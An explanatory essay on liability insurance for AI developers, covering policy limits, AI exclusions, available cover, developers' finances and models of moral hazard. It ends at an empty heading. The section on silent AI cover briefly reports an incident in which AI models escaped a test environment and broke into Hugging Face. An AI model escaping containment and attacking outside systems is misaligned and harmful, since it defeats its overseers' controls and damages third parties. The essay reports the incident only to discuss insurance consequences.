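# Limits in liability insurance for AI developers: effects on moral hazard and innovation

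## Policy limits, liability caps and moral hazard

Third-party liability insurance pays what a policyholder legally owes to people it has harmed, whereas first-party insurance, such as home fire insurance, pays for the policyholder's own losses. Companies that develop AI systems can buy liability insurance, which normally has a limit on how much the insurer will pay. This limit matters to developers because the fear of paying damages gives them one reason to prevent harm. It matters at least as much to the people an AI system might injure, because it affects whether anyone can pay them.

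People have long worried that liability insurance undermines the law. Courts award damages partly to discourage carelessness, and a company that can pass the damages on to an insurer has less to fear. The legal economist Steven Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), notes that liability insurance would have been thought immoral in the early nineteenth century, and that the Soviet Union banned it completely. The business still grew, and by 1990 insurers made about 93.5 per cent of payments in the United States under tort law, which lets people sue over wrongful injury.

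### An invented accident

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that writes and installs software updates. One customer makes the control software for refrigerated warehouses. A flaw in the agent causes one update to switch off the temperature alarms, and stock spoils in warehouses across the country. The stock belongs to fifty food and drug companies that have never dealt with the developer, and all of them sue it. The courts find the developer negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, and order it to pay each company $800,000, or $40 million in total.

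This example assumes that the developer's policy covers a loss of this kind, although Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, finds that very few existing policies expressly cover risks specific to AI. An insurer that puts the chance of such an accident at 1 per cent a year expects to lose $50,000 a year on a $5 million limit, so the developer's yearly premium must cover that amount plus the insurer's costs and profit.

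The developer pays the first $250,000 of any claim, an amount called the retention (a deductible is one form of retention). Above that, the insurer pays up to $5 million for any one claim (the per-claim limit) and up to $10 million for all claims under the policy (the aggregate limit). Car insurance has a similar structure. When *Liability Insurance as Tort Regulation* (Baker, 2005) was written, Connecticut required coverage of at least $20,000 for each injured person and $40,000 for each accident, however many people were hurt.

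Fighting the lawsuits costs $1.25 million. The developer pays the first $250,000 as its retention and the insurer pays the other $1 million, but policies differ on whether that $1 million counts against the limit. Under the standard American form for commercial general liability, which covers injury and property damage, such payments "will not reduce the limits of insurance" (quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *General Provisions of the CGL*, 2018). Professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in skilled work, more often count legal fees against the limit, according to IRMI's glossary entry *Defense Within Limits*. PropertyCasualty360's *Avoiding Bad Faith Perils of Defense Within Limits Policies* (2016) reports that critics call these policies "wasting" or "cannibalizing" because a long enough legal fight can leave nothing for the victims.

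If this developer has a wasting policy, $4 million of its $5 million remains for the fifty companies. The developer has $20 million of its own left and no other creditors. It pays the whole sum and goes bankrupt, leaving $16 million unpaid. Each company receives $480,000 of the $800,000 the court awarded it, before bankruptcy costs.

### Fifty lawsuits under one limit

Many lawsuits can share one policy limit if they arise from the same error. Trout gives the example of a data breach that affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer still owes at most $5 million, because the per-claim limit applies to the underlying error and not to each suit. A "related claims" clause produces this result. Under the policy in one New York case, several claims that arise from one wrongful act, or from a series of related ones, "shall be considered a single Claim". Simpson Thacher's *New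 York Court Rules That Four Underlying Actions Arose Out of Related* (2022) reports that the policyholder, a law firm facing four lawsuits over its work for the broadcaster DirecTV, sought the full aggregate limit, but the court allowed only a single $1 million limit. *Seven Civil Lawsuits Constitute a Single Claim* describes a dispute over seven lawsuits in which the court noted that "related" in California covers logical as well as causal connections.

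An American appeals court treated three faulty audits of the same mortgage company as one claim. The auditor had examined the company in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and each time had failed to check the source documents that would have exposed a fraud. Because of the ruling, it could draw on only $1 million, even though its policy had up to $3 million in aggregate limits, according to Law360's *Insured Takeaways From 10th Cir. Interrelated Claims Ruling* (2024). A court might well apply the same reasoning to a developer that released three versions of a model with the same untested weakness. The developer could not be sure, though, because courts vary in what they count as related (Lohmann, *The complexities of interrelated claims disputes*, 2025).

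WTW's *One claim or two or more* (2024), a commentary from a large insurance broker, notes that merging a series of small claims can also help the policyholder, who then pays one retention instead of many. If each of the fifty companies had lost only $200,000, fifty separate claims would all have fallen below the $250,000 retention, and the insurer would have paid no damages. For a single claim of $10 million, it would have paid the full per-claim limit.

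When a company wants more cover than one insurer will sell it, it buys policies in layers, which the industry calls a tower. The first insurer pays up to its limit, and an excess insurer then pays sums "in excess of the Underlying Insurance", in the words of a contract quoted in Rivkin Radler's *Coverage Concerns In Burning Limits Policies*. If the developer had bought a $10 million excess layer above its $5 million policy, its insurers would have paid the fifty companies $14 million, and the unpaid remainder would have shrunk from $16 million to $6 million. My Construction Expert's *Related Acts Provisions in Professional Liability Policies* explains that claims from two policy years reach two towers if they are unrelated, but only one if they are related.

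Which year's policy pays depends on the kind of policy. Suppose the stock spoils in 2027 and the first lawsuit arrives in 2029. Under an occurrence policy, the 2027 insurer pays because the damage happened that year. Under a claims-made policy, the 2029 insurer pays because the victim made the claim then. Insurers introduced claims-made policies to end the uncertainty over how many old policies a slow-emerging loss might trigger (Insurance Journal, 2016). A developer that lets a claims-made policy lapse will generally have no cover for later suits, even over damage done while it was paying premiums (IRMI, *The Claims-Made CGL Policy*).

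These policies also carry a retroactive date, which limits how far back the cover reaches. Bullivant's *Seven Things About Professional Liability Coverage* adds that related wrongful acts that began before that date and continued after it can fall outside the cover altogether. This could matter a good deal for AI, where the relevant mistake may be a training decision the developer made years before anyone was harmed.

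### Three ceilings

The policy limit is only one of three ceilings on what victims receive, and discussions of AI liability often run them together.

| Ceiling | What sets it | Who bears the loss above it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy limit | The contract between developer and insurer | The developer, for as long as its money lasts |
| Liability cap | A statute | The victims, however rich the developer is, unless the state compensates them |
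| The developer's assets | What the company owns when the judgment arrives | The victims, and perhaps taxpayers |

A liability cap reduces the developer's debt, but a policy limit does not. The developer in the example owed $40 million whether it had bought $5 million of cover or none. If a statute had capped liability for the accident at $10 million, the insurer would have paid $4 million and the developer $6 million. The developer would have stayed in business with $14 million left, and the fifty companies could not have claimed the other $30 million, part of which the developer could have paid.

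Companies have some control over the third ceiling. Baker cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's thesis that corporate groups increasingly put their risky operations in companies with no assets and keep their assets in separate companies that carry no risk. Baker calls the thesis controversial but plausible.

In everyday litigation the policy limit also works much like a legal cap. Baker reports that in Texas in 2002 the payment exceeded the policy limit in only 31 of 9,723 paid liability claims, and that the excess came to $9 million out of $1.8 billion. Baker's explanation is that the insurer controls settlement talks up to the limit but not beyond it, the limit anchors the bargaining, and lawyers on both sides have come to treat insurance as the main source of payment. An insurer that wrongly refuses to settle can also be sued. These were mostly routine claims, however, and fifty companies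 with $36 million still to collect would have good reason to pursue a solvent developer. Baker mentions a similar case, in which directors of the bankrupt telecoms company WorldCom had to put some of their own money into a settlement with investors.

A developer's contracts with its customers may contain two terms that resemble these ceilings but only allocate losses between the two companies that signed. A damages cap limits what the customer can recover from the developer, often to some multiple of the fees. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the customer if someone sues it over the product. The fifty stock owners signed nothing, so a clause capping damages at a year's fees would not reduce their claims against the developer. An indemnity also differs from insurance. The company that gives it is usually not an insurer, holds no regulated reserves against it, and can pay only from its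 own assets and whatever insurance it has bought.

### Why the limit affects safety

Moral hazard is the fall in a policyholder's incentive to avoid harm when someone else will pay for it. Shavell illustrates it with a precaution that costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 harm from 10 per cent to 7 per cent. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces expected harm by $3,000, and an uninsured person who could pay the full $100,000 would take it. Someone with full cover, whose insurer cannot see whether they took it, gains nothing from it and would not take it. With only $60,000 of cover, the same person would have to pay the other $40,000, so the precaution would save them $1,200 on average and they would take it. If the insurer can see the precaution, it can cut the premium for full cover by $3,000 for policyholders who take it, which restores the incentive without a low limit.

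A person without insurance can also lack that incentive. If the same person had $20,000 in assets and no policy, the precaution would be worth only $600 to them, because $20,000 is the most they could lose. Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they have too few assets to pay the damages they could owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such people also have little reason to insure. For someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards damages they could not have paid anyway.

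Moral hazard and a lack of assets can each distort both how carefully a firm does something (its care level) and how much of it the firm does (its activity level). For an oil shipper, care means how well it runs its tankers, and activity means how much oil it moves. For an AI developer, care includes how thoroughly it tests a model before release, and activity includes how many models it trains and how widely it deploys them. The distinction matters because insurers can usually measure activity, such as barrels shipped or number of users, more easily than care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that when insurers cannot observe care, buying cover generally weakens a firm's motive to take care.

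The effect of a higher limit on deterrence depends on the size of the accident, although the points above seem to favor low limits and Trout states that the greater the coverage, the larger the potential moral hazard. In the warehouse accident, if the developer's limit rose from $5 million to $21 million, the fifty companies would receive their $40 million in full, and the developer would still lose its last $20 million. The extra cover would pay only for damages that would otherwise have gone unpaid, so it would not weaken deterrence for an accident of that size. It would weaken deterrence for a smaller accident. With damages of $10 million, the developer would pay $6 million itself under the $5 million limit, but only its retention under the $21 million limit.

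A low limit also weakens the insurer's incentive to promote safety. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that insurers with large sums at stake have strong reasons to model risks, monitor policyholders and insist on safeguards. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but the arithmetic supports it. If a low limit keeps an insurer's expected loss on a developer to $50,000 a year, the insurer will not spend $200,000 a year inspecting how that developer tests its agents.

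## What cover AI developers can buy and what they could pay themselves

Until recently few insurers wrote policies with AI in mind, so a developer facing a large claim will usually turn first to policies it bought for other reasons. Two of these policies might pay for the warehouse accident. Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O), the software industry's form of professional liability cover, might pay when a negligently built AI agent gives wrong information or puts a bug into code. Commercial general liability insurance (CGL) might pay when an agent built into a physical product injures someone or damages property. Trout adds that a few cyber policies might pay if an agent opened a security hole or made a data breach worse. Large companies rarely deal with a developer that lacks CGL and cyber cover, so developers that sell to large companies presumably have both.

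A developer can also have two policies that both exclude the same claim. Tech E&O policies often exclude damage to physical property, and CGL policies often exclude mistakes in professional services. The E&O insurer could therefore refuse to pay for the spoiled food because it is physical property, and the CGL insurer could refuse because faulty code caused the loss.

Insurance is least likely to cover the largest losses. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If the faulty update had blacked out a region's power grid, the developer would probably have received nothing from any of these policies, whatever their limits.

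### Silent AI cover

A policy that doesn't mention AI can still cover AI losses because nothing in it excludes them. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" problem of about twenty years ago, when insurers realized that ordinary business policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, says insurers responded by excluding cyber losses and then selling separate cyber policies.

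So far, developers have mostly benefited from policies that don't mention AI. According to Trout, insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss that had occurred by 2025. Courts also tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor. But a developer may not learn what its policy covers until it makes a claim, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that silent wording could lead to disputes over cyber, E&O and third-party claims.

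An incident in July 2026 shows how such a dispute might start. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing their hacking ability with safeguards off. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a review of the incident written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs. The review advised companies to check how their cyber and E&O policies define "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover an agent that acts on its own.

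The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated in July 2026 that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced, according to CSIS. AIUC, the AI insurance start-up that employs Trout, gains if people take the problem seriously. But researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote its report, and the reinsurance broker Lockton Re had already concluded that CGL insurers do not model or price AI risks.

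### The new exclusions

Most American commercial general liability (CGL) insurers build their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO introduced in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

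ISO defines generative AI as a model that is trained on data and can create content, and Lyons notes that the definition includes code. The agent in the warehouse accident writes code, so a CGL insurer that had added CG 40 47 could refuse all fifty claims. If it had added CG 40 48 instead, the claims for spoiled stock would still be covered. A company whose only product is a generative model would have little reason to buy a CGL policy with CG 40 47.

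Some insurers have drafted their own, wider exclusions. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. Other insurers cover AI losses, but only up to a sub-limit. If the developer's $5 million policy had a $250,000 sub-limit for AI, its insurer would owe no more than $250,000 for the whole accident.

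It is harder to tell how many policies now contain an exclusion. CSIS says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that by April state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. But an insurer with permission to use an exclusion may not use it. AIG told regulators that it had no plans to implement the one it filed, and a coverage lawyer told Jergler only that adoption would probably follow the filings. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both CGL and E&O policies. Verisk has confirmed that it is drafting exclusions for AI agents.

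CSIS reproduces a grid that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 have cover, 9 have limited cover and 90 have none. The grid makes the gap look larger than it is, because a company needs only one policy to cover each kind of loss, and some combinations, such as employment insurance and patent disputes, would not be expected to have cover. Injury and property damage were still covered in the grid, under CGL and product liability, but CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 allow insurers to exclude those losses.

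### Policies written for AI

By contrast, a few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. CSIS and AI Central's *The coverage gap* describe the products below.

| Seller | Who can buy it | What it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA XL (addition to a cyber policy, 2024) | Companies that develop or run their own generative models | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Not given |
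| AIUC | AI companies, among them the voice developer ElevenLabs | Losses from AI systems | $50 million |
| Armilla (backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital) | Mainly businesses using AI | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Testudo (2026) | Medium and large businesses using generative AI | Lawsuits over generative AI, on a claims-made basis | Not given |
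| Munich Re aiSure (2018) | A company with a specific AI system in use | The system's accuracy falling below an agreed level | Not given |
| HSB, part of Munich Re (2026) | Small and medium businesses using AI | Bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury | Not given |
| QBE (addition to a policy) | Companies that can show they comply with the EU's AI Act | Fines under the Act | Not given |
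| PICC, China (pilot) | Not given | Infringement of intellectual property, portrait and reputation rights | Not given |

The London insurer CFC also wrote AI cover into seven of its existing products in June 2026.

Most of this cover is for businesses that use AI. Of the eight products, AXA XL's and AIUC's most clearly cover developers, and AXA XL's excludes companies that only use someone else's model, such as ChatGPT. CSIS suggests a practical reason for this, which is that an insurer can check how a model is trained and tested if the insured company controls it, but a business that rents a model cannot inspect it, and neither can its insurer.

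Several of the products would do little for the victims of an accident. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model misses its agreed accuracy, whether or not anyone sues, and QBE's addition pays fines that go to a government. The limits are also low. CSIS puts the top of this market at $25 million to $50 million for each policyholder. If the accident was covered, a $50 million policy could have paid the fifty warehouse companies in full, but a $25 million policy would have left the developer to pay a large part of the $40 million.

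### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

The largest developers can buy more than this, although the public evidence is limited. CSIS cites an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that the broker Aon had arranged cover of "up to $300 million" for OpenAI against emerging AI risks. The figure came from unnamed people familiar with the policy and is now more than a year old.

CSIS gives no coverage limit for Anthropic, but the company seems to have paid most of one very large claim itself. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. CSIS states that the money came from the company's balance sheet. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it.

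Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, which is an insurance company owned by its policyholder. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". If OpenAI put $500 million into one, it would have $500 million less elsewhere, so people it harmed could not collect more in total unless the captive bought outside reinsurance. A captive could still help them a little by setting money aside before the company spends it.

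Anthropic has also reportedly considered using money from investors to pay future settlements. This would be self-insurance, because the money investors pay for new shares belongs to the company.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its current policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm an incident could cause, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also says the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover such harm. Companies include many warnings in prospectuses so that shareholders cannot later claim they were misled. These passages are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe, but better evidence that it has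 looked for cover and not found enough.

Developers' contracts with customers limit some of their liabilities and add others. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid over the previous twelve months, and CSIS says Anthropic's terms are comparable. Both companies promise to indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, and Sellers reports that Anthropic has given indemnities with no cap. An uncapped indemnity could cost the company far more than any policy it can buy would cover.

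### Why insurers keep the limits low

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. They include whether losses happen at random, how large they can be, how much the insurer can find out, and whether the law allows the cover. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied the criteria to generative AI in October 2025. By CSIS's account, generative AI failed three, had significant trouble with five and passed one. CSIS's detailed discussion gives the three failures as maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry, but its key findings list loss frequency instead of average loss.

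Maximum possible loss is a problem for insurers because many businesses use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells a $5 million policy to each of 1,000 businesses, and each business has a 1 per cent chance a year of an AI accident that uses up its limit. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $50 million. If the accidents are independent, it will face more than twenty claims in fewer than one year in 500, so a fund of $100 million will nearly always be enough. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use one model, and the only danger is a defect that would affect them all at once. The average is still $50 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other.

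Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

This argument explains insurers' caution about businesses that use AI better than it explains a low limit for a developer. If the developer's policy has a related claims clause, the insurer might owe only one limit, however many lawsuits followed. But the same insurer may also have insured hundreds of the developer's customers and would have to pay on their policies in the same year.

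Insurers also have very little loss history. CSIS cites four cases to show how widely losses vary: C$812 for a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented, $25 million that fraudsters took from the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake video call, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. CSIS attributes all four to AI systems confidently generating false content. That does not fit the Anthropic case, which concerned how the company obtained its training data, and it hardly fits the Arup case, where criminals used the AI deliberately. An insurer that priced each kind of loss separately would see less variation within each kind, but would have even fewer cases to base each price on.

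The remaining failure is information asymmetry, because the developer knows far more than the insurer about how it builds and tests its models. The insurer cannot easily detect moral hazard or tell whether the riskiest companies are the keenest to buy (adverse selection). A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London market found that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Insurers' access to models can get worse as the models become more capable. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted users because of its hacking ability, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re complained that such restrictions leave insurers unable to assess the most advanced models.

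Trout estimated the most cover that insurers could ever sell to one company by looking at the customers with the most cover in any industry. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars. A few companies hold several such policies, and Trout judges that their combined cover is "certainly no greater than $20 billion". This is an informed guess from other industries, and no insurer has offered an AI developer anything close to it. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is 1.5 per cent of $20 billion.

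### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several American states have sued OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation by Group of State Attorneys General, Source Says* (2026) described a joint investigation in June. Florida sued that month, and eight attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Texas then sued OpenAI for allegedly deceiving and harming its residents (Klibanoff, *Texas Attorney General Sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

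OpenAI's insurance might not cover much of this, even with a higher limit. States often seek penalties, which liability policies commonly exclude. Consumer protection laws also tend to set a penalty for each violation, so the total is very hard to predict for a product with so many users.

Private claims fit the policies better. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. The *New York Times* and a group of authors are suing it over copyright. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to fund defenses for the wider AI community, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed. If OpenAI paid that sum and its insurers accepted the claim, it would use up a third of OpenAI's reported cover. A copyright settlement the size of Anthropic's would be five times that cover.

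### Could they pay $20 billion?

In 2025 Trout asked whether each major developer would go bankrupt if a court ordered it to pay $20 billion, the most that insurers could conceivably cover. Trout found that the big technology companies could pay, most start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise more money to do so. Some of these findings are now out of date.

| Developer | Figures Trout used in 2025 | What has changed | Would $20 billion bankrupt it? |
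|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions each | Nothing that weakens the result | No |
| Anthropic | Valuation about $60 billion; yearly revenue running at about $2 billion | $131 billion on hand; about $17 billion of revenue in one quarter | No |
| OpenAI | Valuation $300 billion; loss of about $5 billion in 2024 | More lawsuits | Probably not, if investors stay willing |
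| xAI | Valuation $80 billion; revenue running at $100 million a year | SpaceX now owns it | Depends on whether SpaceX would pay |
| Mistral, Cohere, Imbue | Yearly revenue from under $10 million to about $100 million | No newer figures used | Yes, on the 2025 figures |

Anthropic's financial position has changed the most. Investors valued it at $183 billion in December 2025 and at nearly $1 trillion six months later, according to Fortune (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that, outside banking, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves at the end of June. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15 per cent of Anthropic's cash and leave it with $111 billion.

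That cushion could shrink quickly. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing, and a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The commitments are nearly seven times its cash. Williams calculates that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending on computing. If growth stalled, Anthropic might be much poorer by 2029, and anyone who won a judgment against it then might have to compete with cloud providers for payment. A stock market listing would bring in more money, but Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves the number of shares and the price blank.

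Whether OpenAI could pay still depends on investors. At its March 2025 valuation of $300 billion, it could raise $20 billion by selling new shares equal to about 6 per cent of the enlarged company. If the accident behind the judgment cut the valuation to $60 billion, the new shares would have to equal 25 per cent. Trout worries that investors might rush to sell instead, which could force the company into bankruptcy.

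In 2025 Trout counted xAI as fairly safe because Elon Musk backed it and it controlled a valuable supercomputer. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies SpaceX as xAI's owner, so xAI now has a much larger parent company. But if SpaceX keeps xAI's operations in a separate company, as in the arrangement LoPucki described, victims might have no claim on SpaceX's assets.

The small developers could not pay even a much smaller judgment. Trout puts Mistral's valuation at about $6 billion, but most of what such start-ups have is software, know-how and staff who can leave, none of which creditors can easily sell. Imbue's revenue is below $10 million a year, so even the $40 million warehouse judgment would exceed four years' revenue. A $50 million policy would greatly increase the compensation available to people a company like Imbue might harm, but it would add less than 0.04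 per cent to the cash Anthropic already has.

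## How the size of the limit changes the incentive to take care

In the warehouse example, a higher limit weakened deterrence only when it covered damages that the developer could have paid itself. Covering damages that the developer could not have paid can even make it more careful, because it must now pay a premium for that cover. If taking care lowers the premium, the developer has a reason to take care that it lacked before.

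### Shavell's theory

Shavell worked out much of this in three articles. Trout cites the first, *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979), alongside work by Joseph Stiglitz and Mark Pauly for the modern theory of moral hazard, in which the problem arises from what insurers cannot observe.

The two later articles added people who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. In the 2005 version, a person chooses a level of care x, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar. But a person with assets y cannot pay more than y, so they minimize x + p(x) × min(y, h), where min(y, h) is the smaller of y and h. Shavell proves that anyone whose assets are less than the harm takes too little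 care, and that the less they own, the less care they take.

Insurance can improve on this. Suppose someone with $100,000 could cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, cutting the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves them $100 on average. If they have $500,000 of cover and the insurer adjusts the premium to the risk, the same cut also takes $500 off the premium. If the premium doesn't depend on how much care they take, insurance can even weaken their incentive slightly, because after paying a premium of, say, $10,000, they have only $90,000 left to lose. Shavell calls this a premium-related moral hazard, to distinguish it from the ordinary kind.

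The 1986 article uses an electric utility with a nuclear plant to show what insurers can and cannot observe. An insurer can easily verify that the utility has installed a safety device, but it may be unable to tell how well the utility trains its operators. Insurance would then encourage the utility to install the device but discourage it from training its operators well. Similarly, an insurer could check whether an AI developer has put a spending limit on its agents more easily than it could check how seriously the staff take a worrying test result.

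Shavell also found that when insurers cannot observe how much care buyers take, buyers choose less than full cover. An insurer offering full cover would have to charge them the premium of a careless person, so they do better by keeping some of the risk and paying less. A limit can therefore be part of a sensible contract even when the insurer could afford to offer full cover.

### A model of one large accident

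A single formula can combine the two problems. A developer with assets A might cause an accident with loss L, and its policy has a limit K. Some precaution would lower the yearly chance of the accident by d. The premium pass-through, t, is the share of any change in the insurer's expected loss that shows up in the developer's premium. The developer's expected yearly saving from the precaution is

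d × [t × min(K, L) + min(A, max(L − K, 0))]

The first part inside the square brackets concerns the premium. The insurer would pay the smaller of the limit and the loss, so the precaution lowers its expected payments by d × min(K, L). The developer receives a share t of that reduction through a lower premium, from none of it when t is 0 to all of it when t is 1.

The second part concerns what the developer pays from its own assets. If the loss exceeds the limit, the developer pays the difference, L − K, until its assets run out. Otherwise it pays nothing.

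The formula assumes that the policy has no deductible, that the accident has only one possible size, and that premiums are small relative to the developer's assets. It also assumes strict liability, under which the developer owes damages for any accident it causes, however careful it was.

Suppose an AI accident would cause $10 billion in losses and the developer has $4 billion in assets. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, AXRP's 2024 interview with a law professor at Touro, cites the figure of about $10 million that American regulators use to value a life. At that value, the loss corresponds to roughly 1,000 deaths, although Weil notes that court awards tend to be somewhat lower. If a precaution costs $60 million a year and cuts the annual chance of the accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it is worth $100 million a year to society, so the developer ought to take it. Without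 insurance, however, the developer would save only 1 per cent of its $4 billion, or $40 million a year, and would skip the precaution.

This table gives the developer's yearly saving, in millions of dollars, at different limits.

| Policy limit | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| $2 billion | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| $4 billion | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| $6 billion | 40 | 70 | 100 |
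| $8 billion | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| $10 billion | 0 | 50 | 100 |

With t = 0.5, the saving peaks at a limit of $6 billion, which is the loss minus the developer's assets (L − A). At any lower limit, the accident bankrupts the developer. Each extra $1 billion of cover pays victims who would otherwise have received nothing, and adds $5 million to the reward for care through the premium. Above $6 billion, extra cover protects the developer's own assets. Each extra $1 billion still adds $5 million through the premium, but removes $10 million of the developer's own expected loss.

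The developer takes the $60 million precaution only if it saves more than $60 million, so with a pass-through of 0.5 the limit has to be between $4 billion and $8 billion. If the pass-through is below one-third, the precaution isn't worthwhile at any limit, because even the largest saving would be less than $60 million. With full cover of $10 billion, the precaution is worthwhile only if the pass-through is above 0.6. If the pass-through is below 0.4, full cover gives the developer less incentive to take care than having no insurance.

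When t = 0, a limit of up to $6 billion does not weaken the incentive to take care, although Shavell finds that insurance generally does when insurers cannot observe care. This small difference comes from the assumption about premiums. An insurer that covered only its expected loss would charge $60 million to $120 million a year for a $6 billion limit, or 1.5 to 3 per cent of the developer's assets. Paying this would reduce the $40 million saving by about $1 million at most. The effect would be much larger for a start-up with $500 million in assets.

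Today's limits would make little difference on this scale. A $300 million policy, the size OpenAI reportedly holds, would add at most $3 million to the $40 million saving, even with perfect pass-through.

The developer would also have little reason to buy the limit that gives it the strongest incentive to take care, since all $6 billion would go towards damages it could not have paid itself. Shavell proved in 1986 that a risk-neutral injurer (one who cares only about average gains and losses) with assets below the harm would buy no cover. Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral. On that view, a developer would buy $6 billion of cover for this accident only if a customer or a law required it.

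The cover would also affect the developer's activity level, regardless of pass-through. With a 2 per cent chance of the $10 billion accident, releasing the model causes expected harm of $200 million a year. Suppose the release would earn the developer $150 million and benefit nobody else. An uninsured developer expects to pay $80 million in damages, so it goes ahead. If it had to carry a $6 billion limit, it would also pay a $120 million premium, raising its expected costs to $200 million and making the release unprofitable. The insurer does not need to know how careful this developer is, provided it estimates the average risk about right.

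### If the developer has to be negligent

Under the negligence rule, which the courts applied in the warehouse case, a developer owes nothing if it took the care the law requires. Shavell shows that this rule gives people with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. If the law required the $60 million precaution, taking it would eliminate the developer's expected payment of $80 million instead of halving it, so the uninsured developer would take the precaution after all.

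That result depends on courts demanding the right precautions. Trout says that in practice courts mostly compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If no other developer took the $60 million precaution, a court might not require it, and a developer that took it would save nothing in damages. In Shavell's model, the developer would also have little need for insurance, because people who expect to meet the standard of care buy it only if they are unsure how a court would rule. AI developers have good reason to be unsure, because there is almost no case law on the technology.

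### Smaller accidents and the retention

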